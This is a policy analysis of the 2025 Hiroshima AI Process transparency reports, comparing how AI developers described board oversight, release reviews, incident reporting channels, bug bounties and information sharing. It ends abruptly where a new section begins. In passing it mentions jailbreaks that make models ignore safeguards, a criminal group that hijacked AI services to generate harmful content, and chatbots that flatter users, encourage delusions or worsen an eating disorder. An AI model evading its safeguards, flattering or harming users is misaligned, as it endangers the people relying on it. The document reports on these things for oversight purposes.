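# What AI developers disclosed about governance and incidents in the first Hiroshima AI Process reports

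## The reporting framework and the questions it asked

The Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) is an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence that the Group of Seven (G7) governments began in May 2023, under Japan's presidency. Its main product for companies is a voluntary Code of Conduct that lists 11 actions for organisations developing advanced AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental policy body, runs the Code's reporting framework, a questionnaire in which organisations publicly describe how they apply the 11 actions. Twenty-five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, answered the original 39-question version in 2025. Their reports form the first round and describe practice in that year. Many of the same organisations have since answered a revised questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) launched on 28 May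 2026.

Thirteen of the 39 questions are about how a company governs AI risk and responds to incidents. Their wording matters because a company can answer a vague question without giving specifics.

### From the Hiroshima summit to the launch

The G7 leaders met in Hiroshima about six months after the release of ChatGPT. The Japan Times (2023) reported that they agreed to set up a working group on generative AI and expected the OECD to join it. On 30 October 2023, the leaders welcomed two texts from this work, a set of Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct (G7, 2023). According to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), digital ministers adopted both in December as parts of a wider policy framework.

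The Code at first had no monitoring mechanism. In the text, the G7 only promised to develop proposals for tools that would help organisations "stay accountable". In March 2024, ministers meeting in Trento asked the OECD to find a way to monitor companies that chose to apply the Code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), the OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it with 20 organisations in 10 countries between July and 6 September 2024. These included AI developers, start-ups, universities and firms that specialise in AI compliance and auditing.

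Developers also helped to write the form. The OECD (2024) acknowledged their input when it announced the pilot, and OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names the 17 members of the task force that informed the work. They included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. A few members came from outside the industry, such as SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management. Several of the largest organisations that submitted reports therefore helped to shape the questions they later answered. This is common enough for a voluntary scheme, which needs companies willing to use it. The list gives only names, so it doesn't show who proposed or opposed a given question.

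The reporting framework launched on 7 February 2025, just before the AI Action Summit in Paris. Thirteen companies had already pledged to take part. The OECD (2025) invited first reports by 15 April and said later ones were welcome at any time. All 13 companies filed that year, though Amazon's report did not appear until 31 October.

### What the Code expects on incidents and governance

Three of the 11 actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* cover the subject.

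Action 2 covers the period after a system's release, when developers should find and address vulnerabilities and, "where appropriate", incidents and patterns of misuse. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, whether or not anyone has. An incident, in the ordinary sense, is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, or in which someone misuses or compromises it. The G7 encourages developers to consider bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and to document the incidents reported to them. It also wants reporting channels to be open to a diverse set of people, where appropriate.

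Under Action 4, developers should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents to one another and to governments, civil society and academia. The broad list of information to share includes evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not) and attempts to get around safeguards. But the action does not specify which body should receive incident reports, when they are due, or how severe an incident must be before a developer should report it. Developers should share information with public authorities "as appropriate", and all reporting should safeguard intellectual property. A developer that told no government about any incident could therefore still claim to have followed Action 4 by arguing that no report had been appropriate.

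Action 5 has the firmest wording of the three. The G7 expects organisations to establish and disclose their AI governance policies and the organisational mechanisms for implementing them. Organisations should also have processes for accountability, update their policies regularly and train staff in their duties. The disclosure covers only policies and mechanisms, so a company could meet that part of the action in full without ever using the incident policy it published. The Code does not mention boards of directors. It refers to "internal AI governance structures" and leaves their form to each organisation.

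### The thirteen questions

The OECD turned the 11 actions into seven sections of questions. Section 4, on organisational governance, incident management and transparency, has eight questions, and five more in Sections 1 and 2 cover related topics. The table paraphrases the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* in plain language.

| Question | In plain words |
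|---|---|
| 1d | Does the organisation use incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks? (Yes or no) |
| 1e | Does it measure risk by numbers or by judgement, and with what caveats? Can a wide range of people report vulnerabilities and incidents to it? Does it offer incentives for responsible disclosure? |
| 1f | Does it use independent outside experts to find and assess risks, and how? Can third parties report risks, incidents or vulnerabilities to it? |
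| 2g | How does it secure its AI systems? Five sub-questions include how it manages vulnerabilities, how often it reviews security measures and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. |
| 2h | How does it address vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, including after release? |
| 4a | How has it built AI risk management into its governance, and when does it update its policies? |
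| 4b | Does it train the relevant staff in those policies and practices, and how? |
| 4c | Does it tell users or the public about its risk management, and how? |
| 4d | Does it document the steps it takes on reported incidents and keep those records internally, and how? |
| 4e | How does it share information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse with others? |
| 4f | Does it share information about incidents with other relevant parties, as appropriate, and how? Does it report such information publicly? |
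| 4g | How does it share research and best practice on managing risk? |
| 4h | Does it use international standards or best practices for AI risk management and governance? |

Some of these questions overlap. A filer who has answered 4e has little to add at 4f except on public reporting, the only point where the OECD asked directly whether outsiders are told about incidents. Other questions ask for several answers in one box. Question 1e has three parts, and the part on incentives, where a filer would mention a bug bounty, comes last, after a technical question about risk metrics.

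The reports of two large developers illustrate how the form of the questions affected the answers. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) both have only the word "yes" under question 1d. That fully answers the question, but a reader doesn't learn whose incident reports the companies use, how many they see, or whether any report ever changed a decision. Microsoft answered both parts of question 1f, describing its outside testers and then the portal through which researchers can report problems. OpenAI wrote "Yes" and pointed back to its answer on red-teaming, the practice of having people attack a system to find its faults. It had listed its reporting channels one box earlier, under 1e, so a reader who compared the two companies on 1f alone would get the wrong impression of what OpenAI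 had disclosed.

The OECD's *How to complete the HAIP Reporting Framework* puts the time needed at about three to four hours, depending on how easily a company can gather the information. This suggests that the OECD expected companies to summarize their existing practices, since assembling a year's record of incidents and clearing it for publication would take longer.

### What the form did not request

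None of the 39 questions mentions a board of directors, a chief executive or a safety committee. Question 4a comes closest, but a company could answer it properly by describing an engineering review process several levels below the board. Bogen and colleagues later listed board oversight among the details that the OECD might get by adding sub-questions.

The OECD asked companies whether they use incident reports (1d), document their response to incidents (4d) and tell others about them (4e and 4f). It did not ask how many incidents they had, so a company with none that year could give the same answers as a company with a thousand.

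The framework also has no questions about response times. A sub-question in 2g covers how often the company reviews its security measures, but no question covers how fast it contains an incident, how soon it warns the people affected, or how long a reported flaw remains unfixed.

No question covers outside audits, such as a check of whether staff followed the company's own incident procedure in the last ten incidents, and none calls for anyone outside the company to confirm its answers. Question 1f covers independent experts, but their role is to help identify and assess risks, typically by testing a model before release. A company could mention certification against a standard under 4h, but that question only covers whether it uses standards.

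Finally, the form does not define "incident". Questions 1b, 2h and 4e use the phrase "vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse" without distinguishing between the terms, much as Action 2 of the Code does. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) had already proposed separating AI incidents, where actual harm results, from AI hazards, where harm is only possible. If a user tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions and nobody acts on them, this is probably a hazard on the OECD's proposed terms. One company's security team might still log it as an incident, while another company treats it as a routine breach of its usage policy and doesn't log it as one. Both could then write truthfully that they document all reported incidents. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 filers for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations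 for HAIP Reporting Framework*, and many said more generally that the intent of some questions was unclear.

These gaps limit what a reader can infer from silence. If a report doesn't mention the board, the board may play no part in AI risk, or the filer may have answered only what was asked. Silence on bug bounties or public incident reporting should be stronger evidence that the practice is absent, since questions 1e and 4f cover those subjects directly. It still isn't proof, because a filer could answer one part of a bundled question and skip the rest without leaving the field blank.

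### Who filed

Published counts of the first-round reports range from 19 to 25, depending on the date of the count. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists 19 organisations in the first batch, in April 2025. (The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* appears to list 20, but it includes Rakuten twice.) TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, filed on 28 May, which explains why the OECD's September 2025 analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA filed in October and November, bringing the total to 24, the number in the Brookings study. The Indian IT company Infosys filed last, on 29 December, so the OECD list of submissions shows 25 for the year. The OECD's later *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* page describes all 25 as analysed in the September paper, which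 cannot be right because five were filed after it was published.

Of the 24 filers that Bogen and colleagues examined, nine were Japanese, seven American, two Canadian and two German, with one each from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. Eighteen had 250 or more employees and three had fewer than ten. They included the builders of the best-known models, telecommunications operators, IT service firms, a German consultancy that advises clients on AI, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Eight wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as deployers, which use AI systems in their own products or operations. The others mixed the two or took another approach. TELUS Digital marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

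Developers of the most capable models make up perhaps a fifth of the filers, so a statement such as "most filers have an incident process" is weak evidence about them. Meta and Mistral AI sat on the task force but did not file in 2025, and neither did Elon Musk's xAI or any Chinese developer. A report's length is also a poor guide to what kind of organization filed it. Bogen and colleagues list Microsoft's report at 60 pages, OpenAI's at 30, Google's at 28, Amazon's at 23 and Anthropic's at 10. The shortest, from the German consultancy, is 9 pages.

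### The status of a report

Participation is voluntary. The filer writes the report and attests that it is accurate to the best of the filer's knowledge, and the OECD publishes it in full under the filer's name. Under the first-round rules, OECD staff checked that the filer came from an eligible country, that every question had an answer and that the links worked, but would "not assess or verify the substance of submissions". In the disclaimer now on its site, the OECD states more bluntly that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publication. Listing a company does not mean that the OECD endorses its practices or certifies that it complies with the Code.

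The OECD may ask a company for supporting information, which stays private. It may also remove a company from its list of participants if the company provided inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. But because no one routinely checks the substance of the reports, the evidence for a removal would most likely have to come from an outside source, such as a journalist, a former employee or a rival.

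The OECD also told filers to leave out confidential or proprietary data. Much of what a company knows about a recent security breach or an unfixed flaw is confidential, often for good reason, so some of the most informative material on incidents was unlikely to appear in these reports.

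## What the reports said about boards, executives and safety committees

No question asked about boards or safety committees, so each company chose how much of its hierarchy to describe in its answers to questions 4a, on governance, and 4b, on staff training. Of the ten companies covered here (five large American developers, four Japanese companies and one small German consultancy), only OpenAI and Microsoft named a board committee in those two answers. None of the ten wrote there that a particular person or committee can refuse to release a model, though Fujitsu described a check that comes close.

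### Boards of directors

The board matters because it can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI said its board's Safety and Security Committee "has oversight of the Company's risk management decisions". Under 2g, it said the committee also oversees the company's cybersecurity, physical security and insider-threat programme. OpenAI did not define "oversight", which could mean approving each launch in advance or reading a summary afterwards.

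The committee's position has since changed with OpenAI's restructuring. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, overseen by a nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, says the nonprofit oversees safety decisions through the Safety and Security Committee, which can require steps to reduce risk. OpenAI did not describe the committee as having such a definite power in April 2025.

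Microsoft described its board's role under 4b, the question about training. Its answer to 4a covered its principles and policies but left out the board and nearly all of the executive structure. The company regularly reports its progress on responsible AI to the board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy committee and asks for guidance, but it did not mention any role for directors in launch decisions.

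Anthropic, already a public benefit corporation, answered 4a by writing that this status aligns its corporate governance with its mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This status indicates the company's purpose but not who checks a model before release. For the rest, Anthropic referred readers to the Responsible Scaling Policy section of its website. Google and Amazon did not mention a board under 4a or 4b.

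### Who reviews a model before release

Before OpenAI launches a frontier model or another significant product, a cross-functional group of senior leaders reviews the safety evaluations and safeguards and makes recommendations to management. A Deployment Safety Board that OpenAI set up with Microsoft also reviews launches "in certain circumstances". OpenAI did not specify those circumstances or say what happens if the two companies disagree, and Microsoft did not mention the joint board in its answers to questions 4a and 4b.

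Google gave more detail on the timing of reviews. The Responsibility and Safety Council at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, first reviews early ethics and safety assessments of new capabilities, while developers can still change the model. The council later reviews test results, and its decisions "inform releases", which suggests that someone else makes the final decision, perhaps the unnamed executives who carry out what Google calls "leadership reviews". Google also wrote, under 1f, that its "governance groups" periodically receive the results of tests that outside groups designed independently. If the council is one of those governance groups, it sees some evidence that the model's developers did not produce.

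Microsoft's report describes lines of accountability in the most detail. Each major group has a corporate vice-president accountable for following the responsible AI policies. Division leads keep these executives informed and work with "champions" inside the product teams. The vice-presidents sit on a Responsible AI Council, which meets quarterly under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. A central Office of Responsible AI writes the procedures and runs the Sensitive Uses and Emerging Technologies review of risky products.

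A product goes to this review if its foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Employees submitted 396 cases in 2024, and 77% of them involved generative AI. Each review produces requirements for that product, which are often stricter than the company's general rules.

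One of Microsoft's two examples was Smart Impression, which drafts the summary section of radiology reports. The main risk was that a draft would not match the radiologist's findings. The team left the feature off by default and made it impossible to add a draft to a patient's record without a radiologist's approval. The other example was Copilot Voice, a spoken assistant. Its developers added a mechanism that blocks speech that differs too much from the available voices, so that the system would not mimic a real person.

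These details suggest that the review leads to specific safeguards, but Microsoft selected both examples, and both products launched. Microsoft did not report how many of the 396 cases ended in a delay or a refusal. The review mainly covers particular uses of AI. Microsoft has a separate Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, for the most capable models. Under 4a, it described the framework's process but did not name the people who run it.

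Amazon has a central Responsible AI Governance team that coordinates policy across the company. Specialist teams write requirements for the people building products and assess their progress on eight subjects, including safety, fairness and privacy. Amazon did not explain whom the central team reports to or what happens when a product falls short. Its latest answers under the framework are from October 2025, as the OECD lists no 2026 report from the company.

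### Who can stop a release

The large developers rely partly on rules in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Under 1a, OpenAI explained that it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before it can deploy a model with a "High" capability score or further develop one with a "Critical" score.

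As written, this is a real condition on release, but OpenAI did not say who judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, or what would happen if the senior leaders advised against a launch and management wanted to go ahead. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* has a separate section on who is responsible for managing risk, which the 2025 report covered in only a few lines.

Fujitsu, a Japanese IT company, came closest to describing a decision to stop. Its quality-assurance process in Japan includes an "AI Ethics Check" to determine whether a piece of business is ethically feasible. Under 2h, Fujitsu said it reviews all AI business negotiations. But the check applies to customer projects, and reviewing those is different from deciding whether to hold back a general-purpose model that millions of people might use. Fujitsu also did not say who makes the final decision.

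NTT, the Japanese telecommunications group, has three risk levels for AI uses, the highest of which is "unacceptable (prohibited)". The group has a common definition of risk, but each of its service providers writes its own detailed rules. NTT's report does not identify who would enforce a prohibition.

The table covers the answers to 4a and 4b, with details from other answers where marked.

| Filer | Board body named | Executive or committee named | Power to block a release stated? |
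|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Group of senior leaders; Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft | No; the leaders make recommendations |
| Microsoft | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy committee | Responsible AI Council; Office of Responsible AI | No; reviews end in requirements |
| Google | None | Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council | No; its decisions "inform releases" |
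| Anthropic | None | None | No; refers to its Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Amazon | None | Responsible AI Governance team | No |
| Fujitsu | No committee; the board hears of outside advisers' discussions (3b) | AI Governance HQ; Chief Quality Officer (4d) | Partly; an ethics check on whether business is feasible |
| NTT | None | AI risk management office (3b) | No named body; a "prohibited" risk level (1a) |
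| NEC | None | None | No |
| KDDI | None | None | No |
| Data Privacy and AI | None | None | No; it does not develop AI |

### AI as one company-wide risk among others

The Japanese companies generally described AI as one risk within an existing company-wide risk system. NTT considers it a significant risk within the group's risk management framework. Its AI risk management office leads discussions at meetings between the group's companies, and specialists in AI risk and law join a project if an assessment finds systemic risks. Fujitsu uses its group-wide risk framework to escalate AI problems to senior managers, and its Chief Quality Officer is responsible for preventing serious IT system incidents from recurring. The company also shares the discussions of an external AI ethics committee with its board.

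An advantage of this arrangement is that the company can report problems through channels it already has. But it is hard for an outsider to tell how much attention AI gets compared with network failures, fraud and other risks.

The second half of question 4a asked when companies update their policies, and some of the more specific answers came from Japan. NTT named changes in law, new guidelines and significant AI incidents as reasons for an update. NEC, another IT company, said it had changed its policy on image generation because the risk of copyright infringement was higher than with text. OpenAI wrote only that it "regularly iterates" on its policies.

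On oversight, NEC's answer to question 4a only linked to its published principles and mentioned confidential internal rules. One of the linked pages, *AI and Human Rights*, mentions the board. In its current version, the Chief Digital Officer leads AI governance under the direction of a Risk Control and Compliance Committee, which the board oversees. NEC also describes AI governance as part of its internal controls, with staff divisions such as legal affairs managing risk.

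The telecommunications company KDDI cited only its AI principles under 4a. Its website describes a Risk Management Committee that the president chairs and that reports to the board, although KDDI presents it as a committee for major risks of every kind. The current versions of both companies' web pages date from 2026, so the arrangements may be newer than the April 2025 answers. Even so, they are a reason not to take "None" in the table as proof that a company's board ignores AI.

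Links also make it harder to establish what a company disclosed at a given time. Seven of Anthropic's eight answers in Section 4 refer to its Transparency Hub, a set of web pages that the company can edit at any time. By July 2026, the hub's *Voluntary Commitments* page listed three channels through which employees can raise safety concerns, including an anonymous one for reporting possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. This gives staff a way to object if managers ignore the rules, but readers can't assume that the page had the same text when Anthropic filed its report.

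Fujitsu named an AI Governance HQ under 4b, but a linked governance page on its website describes an AI Ethics Office, set up in February 2022, as leading on governance strategy. According to a note on the page, the names of organisations were current at the time of publication. The two offices may work side by side, or one may have replaced the other.

Most of this hardly applies to the smallest filers. Data Privacy and AI, the German consultancy, wrote that its risk management follows ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. Many of its other answers are advice to clients, including a recommendation under 1h to set up an ethics board or add an AI ethics expert to an existing committee. The consultancy has no model to release, so it would be unfair to fault it for lacking a safety committee.

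### Staff training

All ten filers described some form of training or instruction under 4b. Anthropic teaches all new staff about its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI gives role-specific training and annual compliance refreshers for everyone. Google trains staff on its AI principles and on safety and security. Amazon has custom courses and an internal machine-learning curriculum, part of which is open to customers. Fujitsu, NEC and KDDI also listed internal courses, and the German consultancy had made a webinar. NTT was still preparing materials for the whole group.

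Only Microsoft gave a completion rate for its mandatory ethics course, which 99% of employees had finished by 22 January 2025. Responsible AI is just one part of that course, so the figure is weak evidence that a product manager would recognise a launch that needs review. Microsoft also counted more than 540 people in its responsible AI community, over half of them working on it full-time, which is probably a better sign of the company's effort.

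### How far a company's own description goes

The reports are fairly good evidence that the named bodies exist. Microsoft's employees would quickly notice if its Responsible AI Council were fictional, and a company that had volunteered to report would be taking a needless risk by making a false statement to the OECD. The descriptions of what each body is supposed to do are also somewhat credible, although a company can make an advisory group sound more powerful than it is.

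The answers are much weaker evidence of what the bodies do in practice. Microsoft's quarterly council is the only AI oversight body in these answers with a stated meeting schedule. No company reported how often a committee had delayed a launch, or how often management had rejected its advice. Microsoft's figure of 396 cases counts requests, and the company cautioned that a rising number is not a sign of success. OpenAI could have described its senior leaders' role in the same words whether they had objected to several launches in the year before the report or to none.

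## What the reports said about incidents, bug bounties and information sharing

A safety committee can act only on problems it hears about. After a model's release, many of these are found outside the company, such as when a user gets a dangerous answer or a researcher finds a way into other people's accounts. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all gave the OECD some information about how they handle such problems, from receiving the first report to fixing the problem and deciding whether to tell others.

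### How outsiders report a problem

Companies need to hear about both security flaws and harmful model behaviour. A security flaw lets someone do what the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading another customer's chats. Harmful model behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging a user's delusions, can happen even when the software works as intended. Engineers can usually reproduce a security flaw, fix it and confirm the fix. But a model may give a harmful answer in one conversation out of a thousand, and retraining it or adding a filter may only make that answer rarer. A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards, has features of both.

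The difference affects who can expect a reward. The table shows what the four companies disclosed in their reports or on the page that Anthropic linked to.

| Company | Channel for security flaws | Channel for harmful behaviour | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disclosure policy; bounty on Bugcrowd | Model behaviour feedback form | Bounty reports; no reward mentioned for the form |
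| Google | Vulnerability Reward Program | Feedback buttons in its products | "Issues" in AI products, without saying which |
| Microsoft | Security Response Center portal; bug bounties | Feedback tools in its products; abuse reports | Bounties cover AI products, without saying which problems |
| Anthropic | Disclosure form; private bounty | Safety email address; separate private bounty | Both kinds, within the private programmes |

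OpenAI separates reports of security flaws from reports of model behaviour more than the other developers do. Its bug bounty runs on Bugcrowd, a company that manages such programmes, while people who find that a model behaves in "unexpected or unwanted" ways can fill in a form. OpenAI also has a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher reports a flaw privately and the company fixes it before anyone publishes the details.

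Google has run its Vulnerability Reward Program for its web properties since November 2010. By April 2025 it had updated the programme to "clarify and encourage" reports of issues in its AI products. "Issues" could include harmful answers, or it could mean only security flaws in products that use AI. If it means only security flaws, most people who have problems with a chatbot would not qualify for a reward.

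Microsoft used even broader wording, saying it encourages people to disclose "issues of concern", including risks and potential incidents, through its bounties, a recognition programme for researchers and its BlueHat security conferences. But the portal for these reports belongs to a security team, and Microsoft did not explain how that team would value a report of a problem such as biased hiring advice.

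Anthropic answered the question about bounties with a link to its Transparency Hub. In an archived copy of that page, marked as last updated in November 2024, Anthropic (2024) listed two bounties on HackerOne, another company that manages such programmes, one for security vulnerabilities and one for "model safety issues". Anthropic was the only one of the four to describe a bounty specifically for safety. Another version of the page referred to "vulnerabilities in our models", which sounds narrower because it would include a jailbreak but probably not a model's habit of flattering its users.

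Both bounties were private, which normally means only invited researchers can take part. Everyone else could use the disclosure form, an email address for safety problems and jailbreaks, or informal contact with the company's researchers.

None of the four companies stated in these answers how much it pays, how many reports it receives or how many lead to a change, though Google mentioned a separate review of its programme in 2024. The answers are good evidence that the channels exist, since anyone can look for a form or a bounty page, but they don't indicate whether a report about harmful behaviour gets the same attention as one about a security flaw.

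### Who decides how serious it is

Triage, the sorting of reports by urgency, largely determines what a company later counts as an incident. Microsoft gave the clearest account of its triage process. Specialists at its Security Response Center assess reports from outside researchers using an "AI bug bar", a set of criteria for ranking problems. If a vulnerability meets the bar, a product team must mitigate it. The Center then checks the fix, with the person who reported the flaw where feasible.

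Flaws that Microsoft employees find go directly to the product team, which decides whether they meet the bar and mitigates those that do. Microsoft mentioned no check by the Response Center in these cases, so the people who built the product may also judge how serious its flaws are. Employees can, however, raise concerns through an anonymous channel.

When a concern seems to need a full incident response, specialists assemble a team and coordinate the search for the cause, the repair and the communication. In a crisis, they can add forensic investigators and communications managers. When Microsoft confirms a problem in one AI service, it also opens "companion cases" so that teams running similar models can check their own. This precaution is especially sensible for AI because many products may depend on the same model and share its faults.

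OpenAI records identified risks in a register, assigns each to an accountable owner and tracks it until it is resolved. The response may involve staff from research, security, legal, policy and other teams, but OpenAI did not specify who ranks the reports or who makes the final decision when these teams disagree. Google has a Detection and Response team that monitors its products and infrastructure around the clock, and tools for quickly blocking content flagged as illegal. It is unclear from this how Google would rank a complaint about model behaviour that is harmful but legal. Anthropic's archived page lists channels but does not describe triage.

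### What the companies record

Question 4d, on documenting the response to reported incidents, is the best for directly comparing the four because it is narrow and a useful answer needs only a few lines.

OpenAI said it keeps logs of triage and investigation, reviews each incident's root cause and corrective actions, and shares the lessons with the relevant teams. It limited this answer to "significant" reported incidents and did not define the word. It keeps the records for internal audits and as evidence for ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and SOC 2, a type of audit report on a service provider's controls. An outside auditor may therefore see some of these records, which gives staff a reason to keep them in order. However, both schemes are mainly about protecting systems and data, so an auditor would have little reason to examine how OpenAI handled a complaint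 that ChatGPT had given someone dangerous advice.

Microsoft reported that after the review, staff list the repairs needed and give each a short-, medium- or long-term deadline based on the severity of the impact. A dedicated team follows the short- and medium-term repairs until they are complete, while the long-term ones join the normal engineering work for future releases. One would expect delays in the long-term repairs, since they compete with new features for engineers' time. Microsoft did not give any deadline in days or months. It presents the reviews to senior executives, including staff of the relevant deputy chief information security officer.

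In its report, Microsoft wrote under 4d that a review follows "each incident", but under 1e that staff "typically" conduct one. The second statement is probably closer to ordinary practice in a company of that size.

Google answered "Yes" to 4d and added that it has "mature incident management and crisis response capabilities", a phrase that appears in two other places in its report. It did not describe a log, a review or a deadline. The most concrete part of its answer describes central repositories that track the lineage of models and data, meaning which data and earlier versions went into a system. These records could help an engineer trace the cause of a fault, but they don't document how the company responded. Google has handled security incidents for decades and very likely keeps detailed files on them, but this answer is not evidence that it does.

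Anthropic linked to the same part of its hub that it had cited for bug bounties. If the page matched the archived copy when Anthropic filed, it explained how to report a problem but not whether anyone records the response.

The OpenAI and Microsoft answers are more useful in practice than the other two because someone could check them. A regulator could pick an incident and ask OpenAI for the root-cause review, or ask Microsoft which repairs were still open after six months. It would be hard to think of a similar request that could test whether Google's incident management is mature.

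### Microsoft's findings for 2024

Microsoft also volunteered findings from its 2024 incidents. It said that none of these "incident-level events" resulted from an AI malfunction or from problems during benign use. All of them involved people trying to get around security measures or misuse Microsoft's products. Some worked alone and others in coordinated networks, and they often exploited differences between the safety systems of different AI products.

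Unlike most statements in these reports, this one is falsifiable, because a single documented incident from 2024 caused by a malfunction would refute it.

How much Microsoft's disclosure covers depends largely on the term "incident-level", which the company did not define. Its product teams collect user feedback and handle much of it themselves, partly through automated fixes for familiar problems. They pass on only concerns that seem to warrant a formal response. For example, if a user becomes ill after an assistant gives wrong information about a medicine, and the product team files the complaint as feedback on accuracy, the case would not count as an incident, even though an AI system contributed to the harm. The disclosure also leaves out malfunctions that nobody noticed or reported.

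Microsoft's process may also favour this result, because the company built its AI incident response on its existing security procedures, and people trained to look for attackers may more easily recognise incidents that involve one. Microsoft also did not disclose how many incidents it had, and finding no malfunctions among three incidents would mean much less than finding none among three hundred. The claim is therefore reasonable evidence that the cases Microsoft escalated in 2024 involved malicious users, but very weak evidence about how often its AI systems harmed people who were using them normally.

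### Sharing with other companies

In March 2025, a few weeks before the four companies filed their reports, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic cited the agreement in their answers on information sharing, while OpenAI referred only to "industry groups".

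The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information:

- vulnerabilities and other exploitable flaws, such as jailbreaks;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or to manipulate them;
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

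Sharing is voluntary and, at the time of the announcement, was limited to member firms. The Forum kept the scope narrow to focus on national security and public safety. It had already helped researchers at member firms warn one another, for instance when Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities.

The agreement covers much less than question 4f asked about. For example, a case in which a chatbot worsened a teenager's eating disorder would not obviously fit any of the three categories. Yet the agreement was the only specific thing Anthropic mentioned under 4f, apart from another link to its hub.

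The Frontier Model Forum has since drawn this distinction itself in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026. It describes information sharing as a continuing, mutual exchange that depends on trust, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a public authority after an event that meets set criteria. The Forum warned that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report, and that very broad reporting rules would make the serious cases hard to pick out. Its members have an interest in narrow rules because they would have to comply with them. But the argument has some force, since an engineer who suspects a weakness will hesitate to warn a rival if the warning could start a regulatory investigation.

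The brief also lists nine permitted uses for the shared information, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use a rival's warning to improve its safeguards or test its own models. This restriction should make members more willing to share, since it bars competitors from using the information to build a better product.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum did not say how many exchanges took place or give an example of a flaw that a member fixed after a warning. In May it was still exploring how to share information with governments.

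Microsoft described a second arrangement, the Microsoft Active Protections Program. Its members receive details of security vulnerabilities before Microsoft's monthly security update, so that they can add protections to their own software or devices sooner. Because it covers security vulnerabilities, it would be of little use for warning others that a model gives harmful advice.

### Telling governments and the public

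The companies attached more conditions to telling anyone else about incidents. Microsoft discloses them to government agencies "when required" and shares common threats with other AI providers "when appropriate". OpenAI makes regulatory disclosures "where required" and shares information about AI incidents more widely "when appropriate", balancing transparency against security and confidentiality. Google's answers to questions 4e and 4f do not mention governments. On Anthropic's archived page, the section on sharing information about risks names the British and American AI safety institutes as testing partners but does not say whether Anthropic tells them about incidents.

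A promise to tell the government when required adds nothing to a company's existing legal duties, and neither company said which laws it meant. "When appropriate" could cover more but, like the similar wording in the Code of Conduct, it leaves the decision to the company.

The companies were more definite about child sexual abuse material. OpenAI reports any confirmed material to authorities such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States, and Anthropic's archived page has a similar commitment for known material that users upload. Both the trigger and the recipient are clear. Firm commitments on other harms would be harder to write, because there is less agreement on what counts and who should receive the report, but this example suggests that vague wording is avoidable.

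OpenAI said it occasionally publishes posts about incidents "with broader impact". For its public reporting, Google cited its company blog and the status page for its cloud services. Microsoft publishes research on new ways of attacking AI systems, and it gave the fullest account of a single incident in the four reports. An international group had used stolen customer credentials to break into accounts with AI services, altered what the services could do, and resold the access along with instructions for making harmful content. Microsoft cut off the access and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. In February 2025, Microsoft named four of the developers behind the group's tools.

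Microsoft had good reason to publicise this case, since it was pursuing criminals and hoped the seizure would deter others. A company has no such incentive when its own product has harmed a customer, so the incidents companies choose to publish are likely to overrepresent attacks relative to malfunctions.

### Two cases from 2026

Two later disclosures give some idea of how these conditions work in practice, but they can't show whether the companies' 2025 answers were accurate at the time.

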